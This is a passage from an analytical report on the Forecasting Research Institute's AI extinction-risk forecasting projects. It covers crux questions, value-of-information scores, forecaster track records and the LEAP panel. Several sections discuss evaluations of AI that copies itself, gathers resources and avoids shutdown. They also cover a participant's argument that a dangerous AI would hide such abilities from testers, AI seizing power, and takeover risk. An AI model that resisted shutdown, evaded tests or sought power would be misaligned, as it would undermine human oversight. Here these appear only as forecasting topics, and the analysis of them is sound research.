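The geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds gives a combined 22% chance of a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48 on average, or by 5.35%, but these figures mix two scales. Weighting the gaps in the table by the combined forecast gives an average of about 21.7 points. The 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure, on which the pair's disagreement falls from 0.493 to an average of 0.466. Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have taken that percentage off the gap in points to get 21.48. The error is small, and either way the best crux in the project would bring a typical pair about 1 point closer.

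A finding by the evaluators would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer only if the evaluators found nothing, in which case Yael's risk estimate would fall by 3.5 points. Across the two camps, most of the expected narrowing also comes from concerned participants who would be reassured by years without a finding, because the median skeptic would become much more worried after a finding but thought one very unlikely.

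Even that narrowing depends on who is right about the chance of a finding. Yael's two conditional forecasts average 22.9%, as they must, when weighted by Yael's 31.5% probability of a finding. If 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks in FRI's calculation only because the combined forecast gives some weight to Blake's lower probability of a finding.

This explains much of what FRI found about convergent and divergent cruxes. Skeptics' forecasts barely move in percentage points, so the gap between the two sides depends mostly on the concerned person's forecast. If a skeptic thinks an alarming event is less likely than the concerned person does, the question tends to be convergent, because the combined forecast puts more weight on the answer that reassures the concerned person. If the skeptic thinks a reassuring event is less likely, the question tends to be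 divergent.

The strongest divergent crux fits this pattern. It was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems share human aims, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if this happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, which combine to about 5%. So most likely fewer than three of the researchers will say this, and Riley will become more worried. On FRI's logarithmic scale, this pair should expect to disagree about 10% more.

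### What a finding would mean to different people

Blake and Yael have a typical score but are otherwise atypical. Kim, another skeptic, would raise a forecast of 0.02% to 5% after a finding. Kim feared an AI that could spread like a computer virus and work in secret. Gus, also a skeptic, would go from 0.5% to 5%. Five concerned participants would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points.

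Ume, in the concerned group, would move in the other direction, from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that a dangerous AI clever enough to do these things would probably be clever enough to hide them in a test, so a model that revealed them would most likely share human aims. Another concerned participant would drop from 25% to 17%. Some in the group reasoned that a finding would show that evaluators were doing their job well.

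Blake's forecast barely moved for a different reason. Much of Blake's 15% came from the possibility that evaluators would push a model into behavior that only looked dangerous. Blake would have given a far lower chance of a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Blake's answer to the METR question therefore partly reflected an opinion of evaluators, and a stricter question might have been a better crux for this pair.

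It is also unclear how much a finding would change the typical skeptic's forecast. In Rosenberg and colleagues' main results, the median skeptic's forecast after a finding is 1%, ten times the starting level, but in an appendix it is 0.25%. The lower figure matches skeptics' quick answers to an almost identical question, so the tenfold rise may not be reliable.

The skeptics' low estimate of the chance of a finding, a median of 1%, also strongly affects their scores. When FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux, the median skeptic would learn about 120 times as much from the METR question as skeptics had expected. If the concerned group is right about the near future, the skeptics would probably change their minds more than the ranking suggests.

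A "no" would be reassuring only if evaluators had tested thoroughly for these abilities. Ume doubted that anyone would think it wise to test them in a sufficiently open setting. If METR and similar groups lack the money or access to run the tests, they could find nothing by 2030 even though the abilities exist, and concerned participants would have no good reason to relax. The value of this crux therefore depends partly on whether someone funds the testing.

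### Which questions ranked high and low

This table gives the median percent of maximum VOI for some of the questions that would resolve by 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Will there be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
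| Will METR or a similar group find the three abilities? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters be at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030? | 0% | 0% |
| Will the US government require testing of AI systems before deployment? | 0% | 0% |

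Concerned participants mostly wanted to know about alignment. The median participant in each camp gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a theoretical solution. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. Skeptics were more interested in whether anyone could build something able to kill everybody, and in real cases of AI seeking power, such as an AI swinging an election on its own initiative. Each camp's preferences match its arguments. Skeptics, for example, had stressed how hard it is to kill everyone and how little real evidence there was of AI seeking power.

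Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the camps' top questions don't overlap, so research on one camp's uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other. The lack of overlap holds for their top-five lists, which rank questions by absolute VOI. When questions are ranked by percent of maximum instead, the METR question comes second for the skeptics, and it is also among the concerned group's top questions. That makes it the obvious candidate for a funder who wants evidence both camps would take seriously, though the skeptics' high score is for the slower version of the question, not the quick one.

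Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the best one for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. FRI thinks participants probably expected that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, there must be new evidence that would persuade them too. It doesn't think they planned to copy their peers.

Questions such as whether superforecasters will be more worried in 2030 are less useful to a funder than their scores suggest. The only way to research such a question is to look for whatever would worry the superforecasters. A high score shows that skeptics think persuasive evidence could turn up, but a funder still wouldn't know where to look for it.

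The low scores are useful because they include several popular topics. Six questions had no value to the median person in either camp. Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and AI risk, and some noted that the United States had grown at around 4% a year in parts of the 1980s and 1990s. Questions about progress in AI abilities often scored poorly too. One asked whether an AI would solve any of a set of famous open math problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant's forecast would be 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, and the median skeptic's forecast would barely differ.

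A question can also score zero because of its wording. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. But they learned nothing from a question about whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this, because some thought such papers would be easy to produce and others couldn't tell what would count as a demonstration. A funder shouldn't drop a subject just because one question about it failed.

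Events that would sharply raise someone's forecast, which FRI calls "red flags," can also rank low on VOI because they are unlikely. One was a pair of AI-caused disasters within three years of each other, with the second much larger than the first. It would raise the median skeptic's forecast to 1.3%, but skeptics gave it only about a 0.25% chance, so it ranked low. The VOI ranking is a better starting point for funders deciding what to study, while the red flags are more useful to those who want a list of warning signs.

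### How far to trust the scores

Every crux's score depends on conditional forecasts, and there is little evidence that anyone makes these well. At most one of a person's two conditional forecasts can ever be tested, because the crux either happens or it doesn't. Testing that one means waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens by 2100. FRI's own staff found such forecasts hard to make and understand.

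FRI also asked for only one of the two conditional forecasts. It calculated the forecast for a "no" from the other three numbers, as in Alice's case, so a careless answer to any of them distorts the result. FRI dropped six of the 647 sets of forecasts because they were inconsistent and seven more because they implied a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. Those 13 were only 2% of the total, but four of them were for the skeptics' top crux, the question about whether superforecasters would change their minds.

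People may also be poor judges of how they will react to events. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet growing political attention to AI led three of them to lower their forecasts during the project. If participants misjudged their reactions over two months, they could easily misjudge how they will react in 2030.

More time for thought changed some answers a great deal. Participants considered the pair of escalating disasters twice, first for about 10 minutes and later for about an hour. After 10 minutes, the concerned group's median forecast if the disasters happened was 37%, up from a starting median of 25%, which made the disasters one of the events that would most increase that group's concern. After an hour, the median was 17%, so the same disasters would reduce the group's concern. Individual answers after an hour ranged from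 6% to 90%. Only four of the 37 questions got an hour of thought, and the other scores could change as much with more time.

With 11 people in each camp, chance also affects the order. FRI tested this by drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and ranking the questions again. The concerned group's question about alignment researchers stayed near the top. The skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question about 75% of the time, but much of the order lower on their list was noise. So the list can support a claim that a question is near the top or bottom, but usually not a claim that the eighth question is better than the twelfth.

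The scores can't be added together either. If two questions would each remove 5% of a disagreement, answering both might remove less than 10%, because the events may tend to happen together. It might also remove more, if one event is alarming only when the other has happened. FRI didn't ask participants about combinations, so the 5% figure for the METR question is little help in estimating how much closer the camps might be in 2030, when they will know dozens of answers.

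The scores also don't show what would make AI safer. Most participants seem to have treated each event as a sign of what the world would be like in 2030. For example, someone might believe that strict US AI laws would reduce the risk, but still become more worried if they passed, because they think Congress would pass them only after alarming events.

### A second way to find cruxes

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, which FRI tried in a separate project. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events in which each branch shows how much an event would raise or lower the chance of a final outcome, in this case human extinction from AI by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking what signs of growing danger they would look for at several dates. The interviews yielded 75 questions,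 and the researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable ones.

Eight skeptical forecasters from the 2023 collaboration then scored some of these questions, along with popular AI questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among those with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

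This is decent evidence that asking experts for cruxes works better than taking popular questions from forecasting sites. But popular questions are easy to beat, since users of those sites choose questions that interest them and rarely look for ones that bear on extinction. It also doesn't show that interviews find better cruxes than the 2023 collaboration did, because McCaslin and colleagues report average scores, which a single person can pull up, while the 2023 rankings use medians.

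That happened with the top 2030 question, which asked whether AI systems would prevent many people in a country from doing things such as voting, moving freely or using their money. The question averaged 3.6% of the maximum score, but one forecaster scored it at 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their forecast a hundredfold if it happened. The other forecasters thought the event was much more likely, and on average it wouldn't have changed their forecasts. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between this group's scores.

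The study also suggests that a camp's cruxes are hard to guess. To choose questions for concerned experts, FRI relied on five colleagues and collaborators who knew such experts well, but their choices were a poor guide. One 2030 question, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second when experts scored it, though the researchers had picked it at random from the bottom half of the ranking. Only four or five experts answered each 2030 question, so this could be chance, but a funder should be wary of any list of cruxes that one side writes for the other.

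Unlike the 2023 collaboration, McCaslin and colleagues asked about combinations of events. Seven of the forecasters considered all 16 possible combinations of outcomes for four of the top questions. Their average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, if all four alarming events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. So several events together could change skeptics' forecasts a lot, though two of the four questions don't resolve until 2050.

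Two of the seven had already raised their forecasts without any of these answers. Between July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, one went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five didn't change theirs. The researchers say that events in those months, or thinking through the combinations, might have caused the change. Both forecasts rose about fourfold, which is more than most of the individual cruxes in the 2023 project would have moved a typical skeptic.

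The method took a lot of staff time. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions, and suggest using language models or paid crowds to draft and filter the questions. The public can already forecast some of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of ten that opened in August 2024.

### What a funder can do with the list

These results give a funder several dozen precisely worded questions and rough evidence about which ones matter to whom. A funder can use them to rule out some projects. If the aim is to change minds about extinction, for example, there is little point in paying for better forecasts of US growth.

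A high score doesn't mean that money can get the answer sooner, so funders also have to judge that when choosing what to pay for. They can do little but wait to see whether major powers go to war. A cheap survey would show whether superforecasters have changed their minds. Research money could help most with the METR question, because evaluators can look for the abilities now, and with the search for a solution to alignment, although finding one wouldn't change skeptics' minds.

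The scores also measure how much an answer would change beliefs, not decisions. A funder who would support the same projects at a 10% risk and a 20% risk gains nothing from a question that would move their estimate from one to the other, however well it scores. To estimate the value of an answer, a funder would have to say which grants would change and how much good the change would do, and neither project asked about that. FRI's staff wrote the questions in 2022 and 2023, so anyone using the list would first need to check which ones have already been resolved.

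## What short-term forecasts show about whom to trust

Some of FRI's questions from 2022 and 2023 now have answers, so funders can start to compare the forecasts with events. Nobody can yet check who is right about extinction by 2100, but if one side has forecast the past few years much better, perhaps funders should believe that side about the rest of the century.

Short-term forecasts can show whom to trust about the long term only if short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy. There is some evidence that AI experts have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters have, but almost none that this makes their forecasts for 2100 more accurate.

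### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by then. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

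FRI expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile by the same assumption. So both groups of forecasters have real skill, in about equal measure.

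The typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

FRI attributes the success of the simple rules to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, people score well mostly by expecting little change. That limits what the overall scores can show about AI risk, because the dispute is over whether AI will cause a sharp break with the past. Someone who always expects continuity will look accurate every year until a break comes, if one ever does.

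### The surprise about AI

AI was the main subject where a lot changed. Three of the questions were about how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. A fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, five years before the experts' median date and ten years before the superforecasters'.

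The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, the probability the experts gave the outcome divided by the probability the superforecasters gave it. The higher the ratio, the more strongly the outcome favors the experts' forecasts. If the results are independent, multiplying the ratios for the three language-model tests gives about 17 to 1 in the experts' favor. A funder who started with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would now be 94% confident that the experts did. Adding the Olympiad result would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1.

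A funder shouldn't believe either number, because the results are not independent. Much the same advance in language models led to all four, so anyone who underestimated it in 2022 was likely to miss on every question. On average, experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If the four results were a single surprise, the ratio would be closer to 2.5 to 1. The right figure is between that and 65 to 1, probably near the bottom of the range.

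These are also only four of the 38 questions, and they stand out because the results were so startling. Since the two groups were about equally accurate overall, the superforecasters must have been more accurate on other questions. They were closer on green technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

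In both AI and climate, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better, or because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to progress fast. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

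The experts did not expect the AI results either. They gave three of the four outcomes a chance of 25% or less. A funder who had planned around their forecasts would still have been unprepared, though slightly less so.

An earlier experiment gives the experts some further support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where actual scores fell at the high end of what they had thought possible. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often events occurred, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The researchers seem to have learned faster from the shared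 mistake. However, the experiment overlaps with FRI's in period and subject, so the two results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

### From test scores to extinction

Even if the experts are better at forecasting AI progress, a funder would still need some reason to think they are also better at forecasting catastrophe. FRI looked for a connection by dividing the tournament's participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and comparing the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The best short-run forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the worst. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

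Accuracy and views of the risk may still be connected. With only 38 questions, luck plays a large part in anyone's score, and a real link is hard to detect among people whose accuracy differs so little. The scores also combine several subjects, so a participant could do badly on AI and still rank well by being right about hydrogen. But on this evidence, a funder can't choose a view of the risk by deferring to the most accurate forecasters, because accuracy wasn't linked to any particular view.

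There are also good reasons to expect a weak link. An estimate of extinction risk depends on how capable AI becomes, what goals it has and how people respond, and test scores bear mainly on capability. Both camps in 2023 expected powerful AI this century, so they disagreed mostly about other things. Fast progress does weaken any skeptical position that relied on slow progress, but a math test can't show how soon robots will improve or how widely companies will adopt AI.

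Distance in time is another problem. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, questions were open for an average of 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock and others on slow-moving trends in world politics. On some types of question, experts still did better than simple base rates 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than over the first two years. Skill may therefore fade gradually instead of vanishing, but nobody has measured how much remains after 75 years.

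Even if a funder ignored all these doubts, the AI results would affect few grants. The tournament's median estimates of extinction risk from AI were 3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. In a rough calculation, trusting both groups equally gives an average of 1.7%. Trusting the experts 2.5 times as much raises the average to 2.3%, and trusting them 17 times as much raises it to 2.9%.

The same calculation would have a much larger effect on the 2023 camps, whose final medians were 20% and 0.12%. The average is about 10% at even odds and about 19% at 17 to 1 in favor of the concerned camp. The tournament's scores can't justify that change, because FRI recruited the concerned group separately. The experts who did somewhat better on MATH and MMLU were mostly different people, and they were far less worried than the concerned group.

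### The 2023 questions so far

The cruxes from the 2023 collaboration let readers compare the camps directly, although most run until 2030. The table shows five, with each camp's median probability and the likelihood ratio each answer would produce.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | If yes, favors | If no, favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI solve a famous open math problem? | 10% | 20% | Skeptics, 2 to 1 | Concerned, 1.1 to 1 |
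| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 1% | Concerned, 25 to 1 | Skeptics, 1.3 to 1 |
| Will the US government require testing of AI systems before deployment? | 80% | 10% | Concerned, 8 to 1 | Skeptics, 4.5 to 1 |
| Will an AI forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters? | 33% | 19% | Concerned, 1.7 to 1 | Skeptics, 1.2 to 1 |
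| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 20% | 3% | Concerned, 7 to 1 | Skeptics, 1.2 to 1 |

The answer to the math question already seems to be yes. FRI's wording requires an AI system to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. That counts as a yes unless a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides that the key pieces of the proof came from people rather than from prompts to an AI.

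That result favors the skeptics, who thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did. It is weak evidence of better judgment, since a ratio of 2 to 1 can easily come from luck and participants had spent only about ten minutes on the question. But it counts against the common view that skeptics can't imagine AI getting much better. They also gave a slightly higher probability than the concerned group, 70% against 65%, that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. They expected less than the concerned group did from AI in other areas, such as robotics.

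The question had almost no value of information, so by the participants' own account the proof should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. If anything, it should leave the concerned group slightly less worried, though it would be surprising if the events of 2026 had reassured many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute could now ask the 22 participants whether they reacted as they had predicted. This would be a rare test of their conditional forecasts, but so much else has happened since 2023 that the effect of one proof would be hard to isolate.

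The METR question looks much closer to a yes than it did in 2023. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the best public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network.

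Working unsupervised for long periods and hacking would both help an AI copy itself and gather resources, but these results don't show that it could also avoid being shut down, which the question requires. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would decide what most of them believed. The question has four years left to run, but the skeptics' median of 1% is harder to defend now than it was in 2023.

On this question, a finding would be much stronger evidence about whom to trust than the lack of one. A finding would favor the concerned group by 25 to 1, because the skeptics gave it almost no chance. If 2030 ends without one, the result would favor the skeptics by only 1.3 to 1, because the concerned group also thought a finding unlikely. The same is true of several other alarming events on FRI's list. A few years without such events would therefore be only weak evidence for the skeptics on any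 single question, even if they were right all along.

Testing rules are an exception, because the camps disagreed so strongly about whether the US government would require tests before deployment that either answer would be informative. So far the government has not explicitly required them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice. Each camp could claim to have predicted this, which is a reason for FRI to decide now how it will judge such cases.

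The answer could tell us more than most about who understands AI policy, even though the median person in each camp expected to learn nothing from it about the risk. The questions that best separate good forecasters from bad ones may not be the ones that matter most to the dispute.

The question about alignment researchers has the same problem. Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers it names, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). That makes it less likely that three of the five will say their estimates have halved. If they don't, the skeptics will earn a little credit as forecasters, because they were more confident that the answer would be no. But the answer would be no because leading researchers are still alarmed, which hardly supports skepticism.

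Nobody can settle the question about forecasting skill before 2030, when FRI would give an AI and ten superforecasters the same 100 questions. Observers disagree about how close AI is to matching human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals won all four, three of them by statistically significant margins, and won by more in 2025 than in 2024. They still lead individual AI systems on the organizers' leaderboard. According to the review, papers that claim AI has caught up are hard to trust because they test models on past questions whose answers can leak into the information the models use.

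Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* is more optimistic about AI forecasters. It puts them close to the accuracy of the best humans and improving fast, and expects that within a year or two they will either level off around the human level or far surpass it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes FRI's account of its survey of superforecasters. It objects to calling their views on when AI will beat them "bullish", and argues that FRI's full report is more cautious than its summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. If AI pulls ahead before 2030, a funder may care less about which group of humans has the better record.

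### How newer forecasts have done

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT appeared, so they might have done better with more warning. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed the previous 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

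In one of Todd's examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was also too low, although he was more optimistic about AI progress than most. He predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

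His ranking of experts above superforecasters matches the tournament's AI results and Steinhardt's experiment. All three concern the speed of AI progress over a few years when AI mostly advanced faster than people expected. In such a period, whoever expects the most progress tends to score well, even without special insight. A slowdown would test the experts better, because it would show whether they can also tell when to expect less progress.

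Forecasters haven't always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with that year's test results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills. On Cybench, a test of hacking ability, they expected 62% and models reached 82%. On simple computer tasks they expected 60%, and Epoch AI first put the result at 66.3% but later corrected it to 72.6%. The forecasts still tended to be too low, but over a single year the errors were modest on most tests.

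Todd's finding about company leaders is a reason to be cautious about trusting whoever has been right. If good forecasts of AI progress gave someone authority on extinction, funders would have to give a lot of weight to people who make their living selling AI. Most funders would rightly refuse, because knowing how fast a technology is improving is different from judging its dangers, and people with money at stake may judge those dangers badly. The same caution applies to AI experts and superforecasters, though their interests are usually less direct.

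### A panel that asks every month

The tournament and the collaboration each gathered forecasts for a few months and then stopped. In November 2025, FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) with 339 experts, who will answer new questions every month for three years. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the launch report, describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and aims to document the full range of their views on AI.

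This design is clearly better for building track records than another meeting of skeptics and concerned experts. It includes far more people, experts and superforecasters answer the same questions, and the questions can cover events a few months away. It is also fairly cheap. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant for the panel comes to about $45,000 a month, although FRI's general funding may also cover some of the cost.

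Some of LEAP's questions directly address the dispute over risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a round about the idea that AI will speed up its own development, one of the concerned group's main reasons for expecting danger soon. In another round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), participants estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The answers could give an early sign of whether superforecasters are becoming more worried, which was the skeptics' top crux. These answers wouldn't settle that crux, because it is about extinction and requires asking the tournament's own superforecasters again in 2030.

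LEAP has not run long enough to show whom to trust. Its 2026 reports mainly describe what people expect, and much of that concerns events years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first round to repeat an earlier question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Changes in those answers show who is revising their views, but not who is right. The same round included questions about near-term progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Those forecasts should be among the first that FRI can usefully score. However, METR has had to add harder tasks as models improve, so scorers will need to check that results from before and after those changes are comparable.

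The panel's forecasts are also easy to misread. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describe an error, since corrected by FRI, in how the launch report presented a question that asked people to predict others' judgments. Such a prediction is different from a person's own probability that something will happen. Questions that resolve on public facts are safer for a funder who wants track records.

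### What has to wait until 2030

When a funder's decision depends on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, AI experts deserve more weight than superforecasters, though even the experts' forecasts may be too low. A group's median forecast is a better guide than any one member's. On most other subjects in the tournament, a funder has little reason to prefer either group and should first check whether a simple trend line does just as well.

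The records don't yet justify moving money from one view of extinction risk to the other. The next large batch of evidence comes in 2030, when most of the 2023 cruxes resolve along with more questions from the tournament. One tournament question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would hardly separate the two groups. Other questions, on spending on computer research, the share of adults in the labor force and the size of the software industry, will help show whether AI is changing the economy as well as passing tests.

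FRI will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight, and whether their views about existential risk differ from those of less accurate forecasters. A funder would have little reason to rely on short-term accuracy for 2100 if it doesn't last even eight years. If it does last, and the most accurate forecasters clearly lean toward one camp, that would be the first real evidence from forecasting records about which camp to trust. Funders would do well to write down how far each possible result would change their minds before they know which side the results favor.

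## What published risk numbers have changed

People can use published estimates without waiting until 2030. The tournament's figures for extinction risk have circulated since 2023, and FRI's newer forecasts already appear in reports written for governments. If these numbers have improved important decisions, the exercises might be worth their cost whichever camp turns out to be right.

### The case for a shared starting point

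Ezra Karger, now FRI's research director, argues that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, mostly without stating them. A congressional hearing on AI risk makes sense only if someone thinks the risk is big enough to matter, yet the speakers rarely say how big they think it is. Published probabilities from experts and superforecasters let everyone else say whether they are more or less worried than those groups, and why. Karger accepts that both groups might be wrong.

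Karger compares this with inflation forecasting. Researchers have surveyed professional forecasters about the US economy since the 1960s, and central bankers track the changes in their answers. But inflation forecasters soon find out how accurate they were, and a central bank can respond to their forecasts by changing interest rates. Extinction forecasters get no such feedback, and there is no obvious policy tool for responding to their forecasts. The forecasts can still help people compare their beliefs, which is most of what Karger wants from them.

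He is cautious about how much officials use such numbers. He says researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that officials will find it easier to trust analysts who explain their reasoning than a number from a crowd recruited online.

A shared risk estimate also helps only if people would act differently at different numbers. One of the 2023 skeptics recommended that officials adopt the same policies whether the risk is 1% or 25%. Officials who would do so have little use for a better estimate.

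### What the numbers do in official reports

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is probably the most prominent public document to use FRI's work. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for it. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, writes in the foreword that the team drew on research by FRI and the OECD to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts.

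FRI's forecasts appear in the section on what AI might be able to do by 2030. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. They also expected driverless cars to remain limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation. Bengio and colleagues use the first forecast to illustrate continued progress in mathematics and the second to show how slowly some industries adopt AI. The section supports both points with other evidence, so neither depends on the forecasts.

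A pilot study produced a more useful forecast. It asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. From these figures, a reader learns not only that experts disagree, but also that both groups think such a speedup unlikely but quite possible, and that one particular development would make them take it more seriously. This is close to what Karger had in mind.

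Still, Bengio and colleagues don't use any of these forecasts to support a decision in the document, because they make no specific policy recommendations. Some government may have acted on one of the forecasts, but we can't tell that from a citation. The math forecast was also too low. By September 2026, seven months after publication, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same problems.

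Bengio and colleagues give no probability when they introduce the danger of losing control of AI. They write that some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. But Asya Bergal hoped to get credible estimates of existential risk when she recommended the tournament grant in 2021. The FRI forecasts that Bengio and colleagues include in their section on 2030 are short-term, and a funder can buy those from an ordinary expert panel without bringing skeptics and concerned experts together.

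Other citations are weaker evidence that the numbers changed anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists FRI's monthly expert panel among its references, but almost any review of AI forecasting would cite that panel. In a call for research on the effects of language models, Coefficient Giving says it is especially interested in conditional forecasts. It names the tournament as an example of the forecasting work it would like to fund, but does not use the tournament's estimates.

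### Abramovitch's case for stopping

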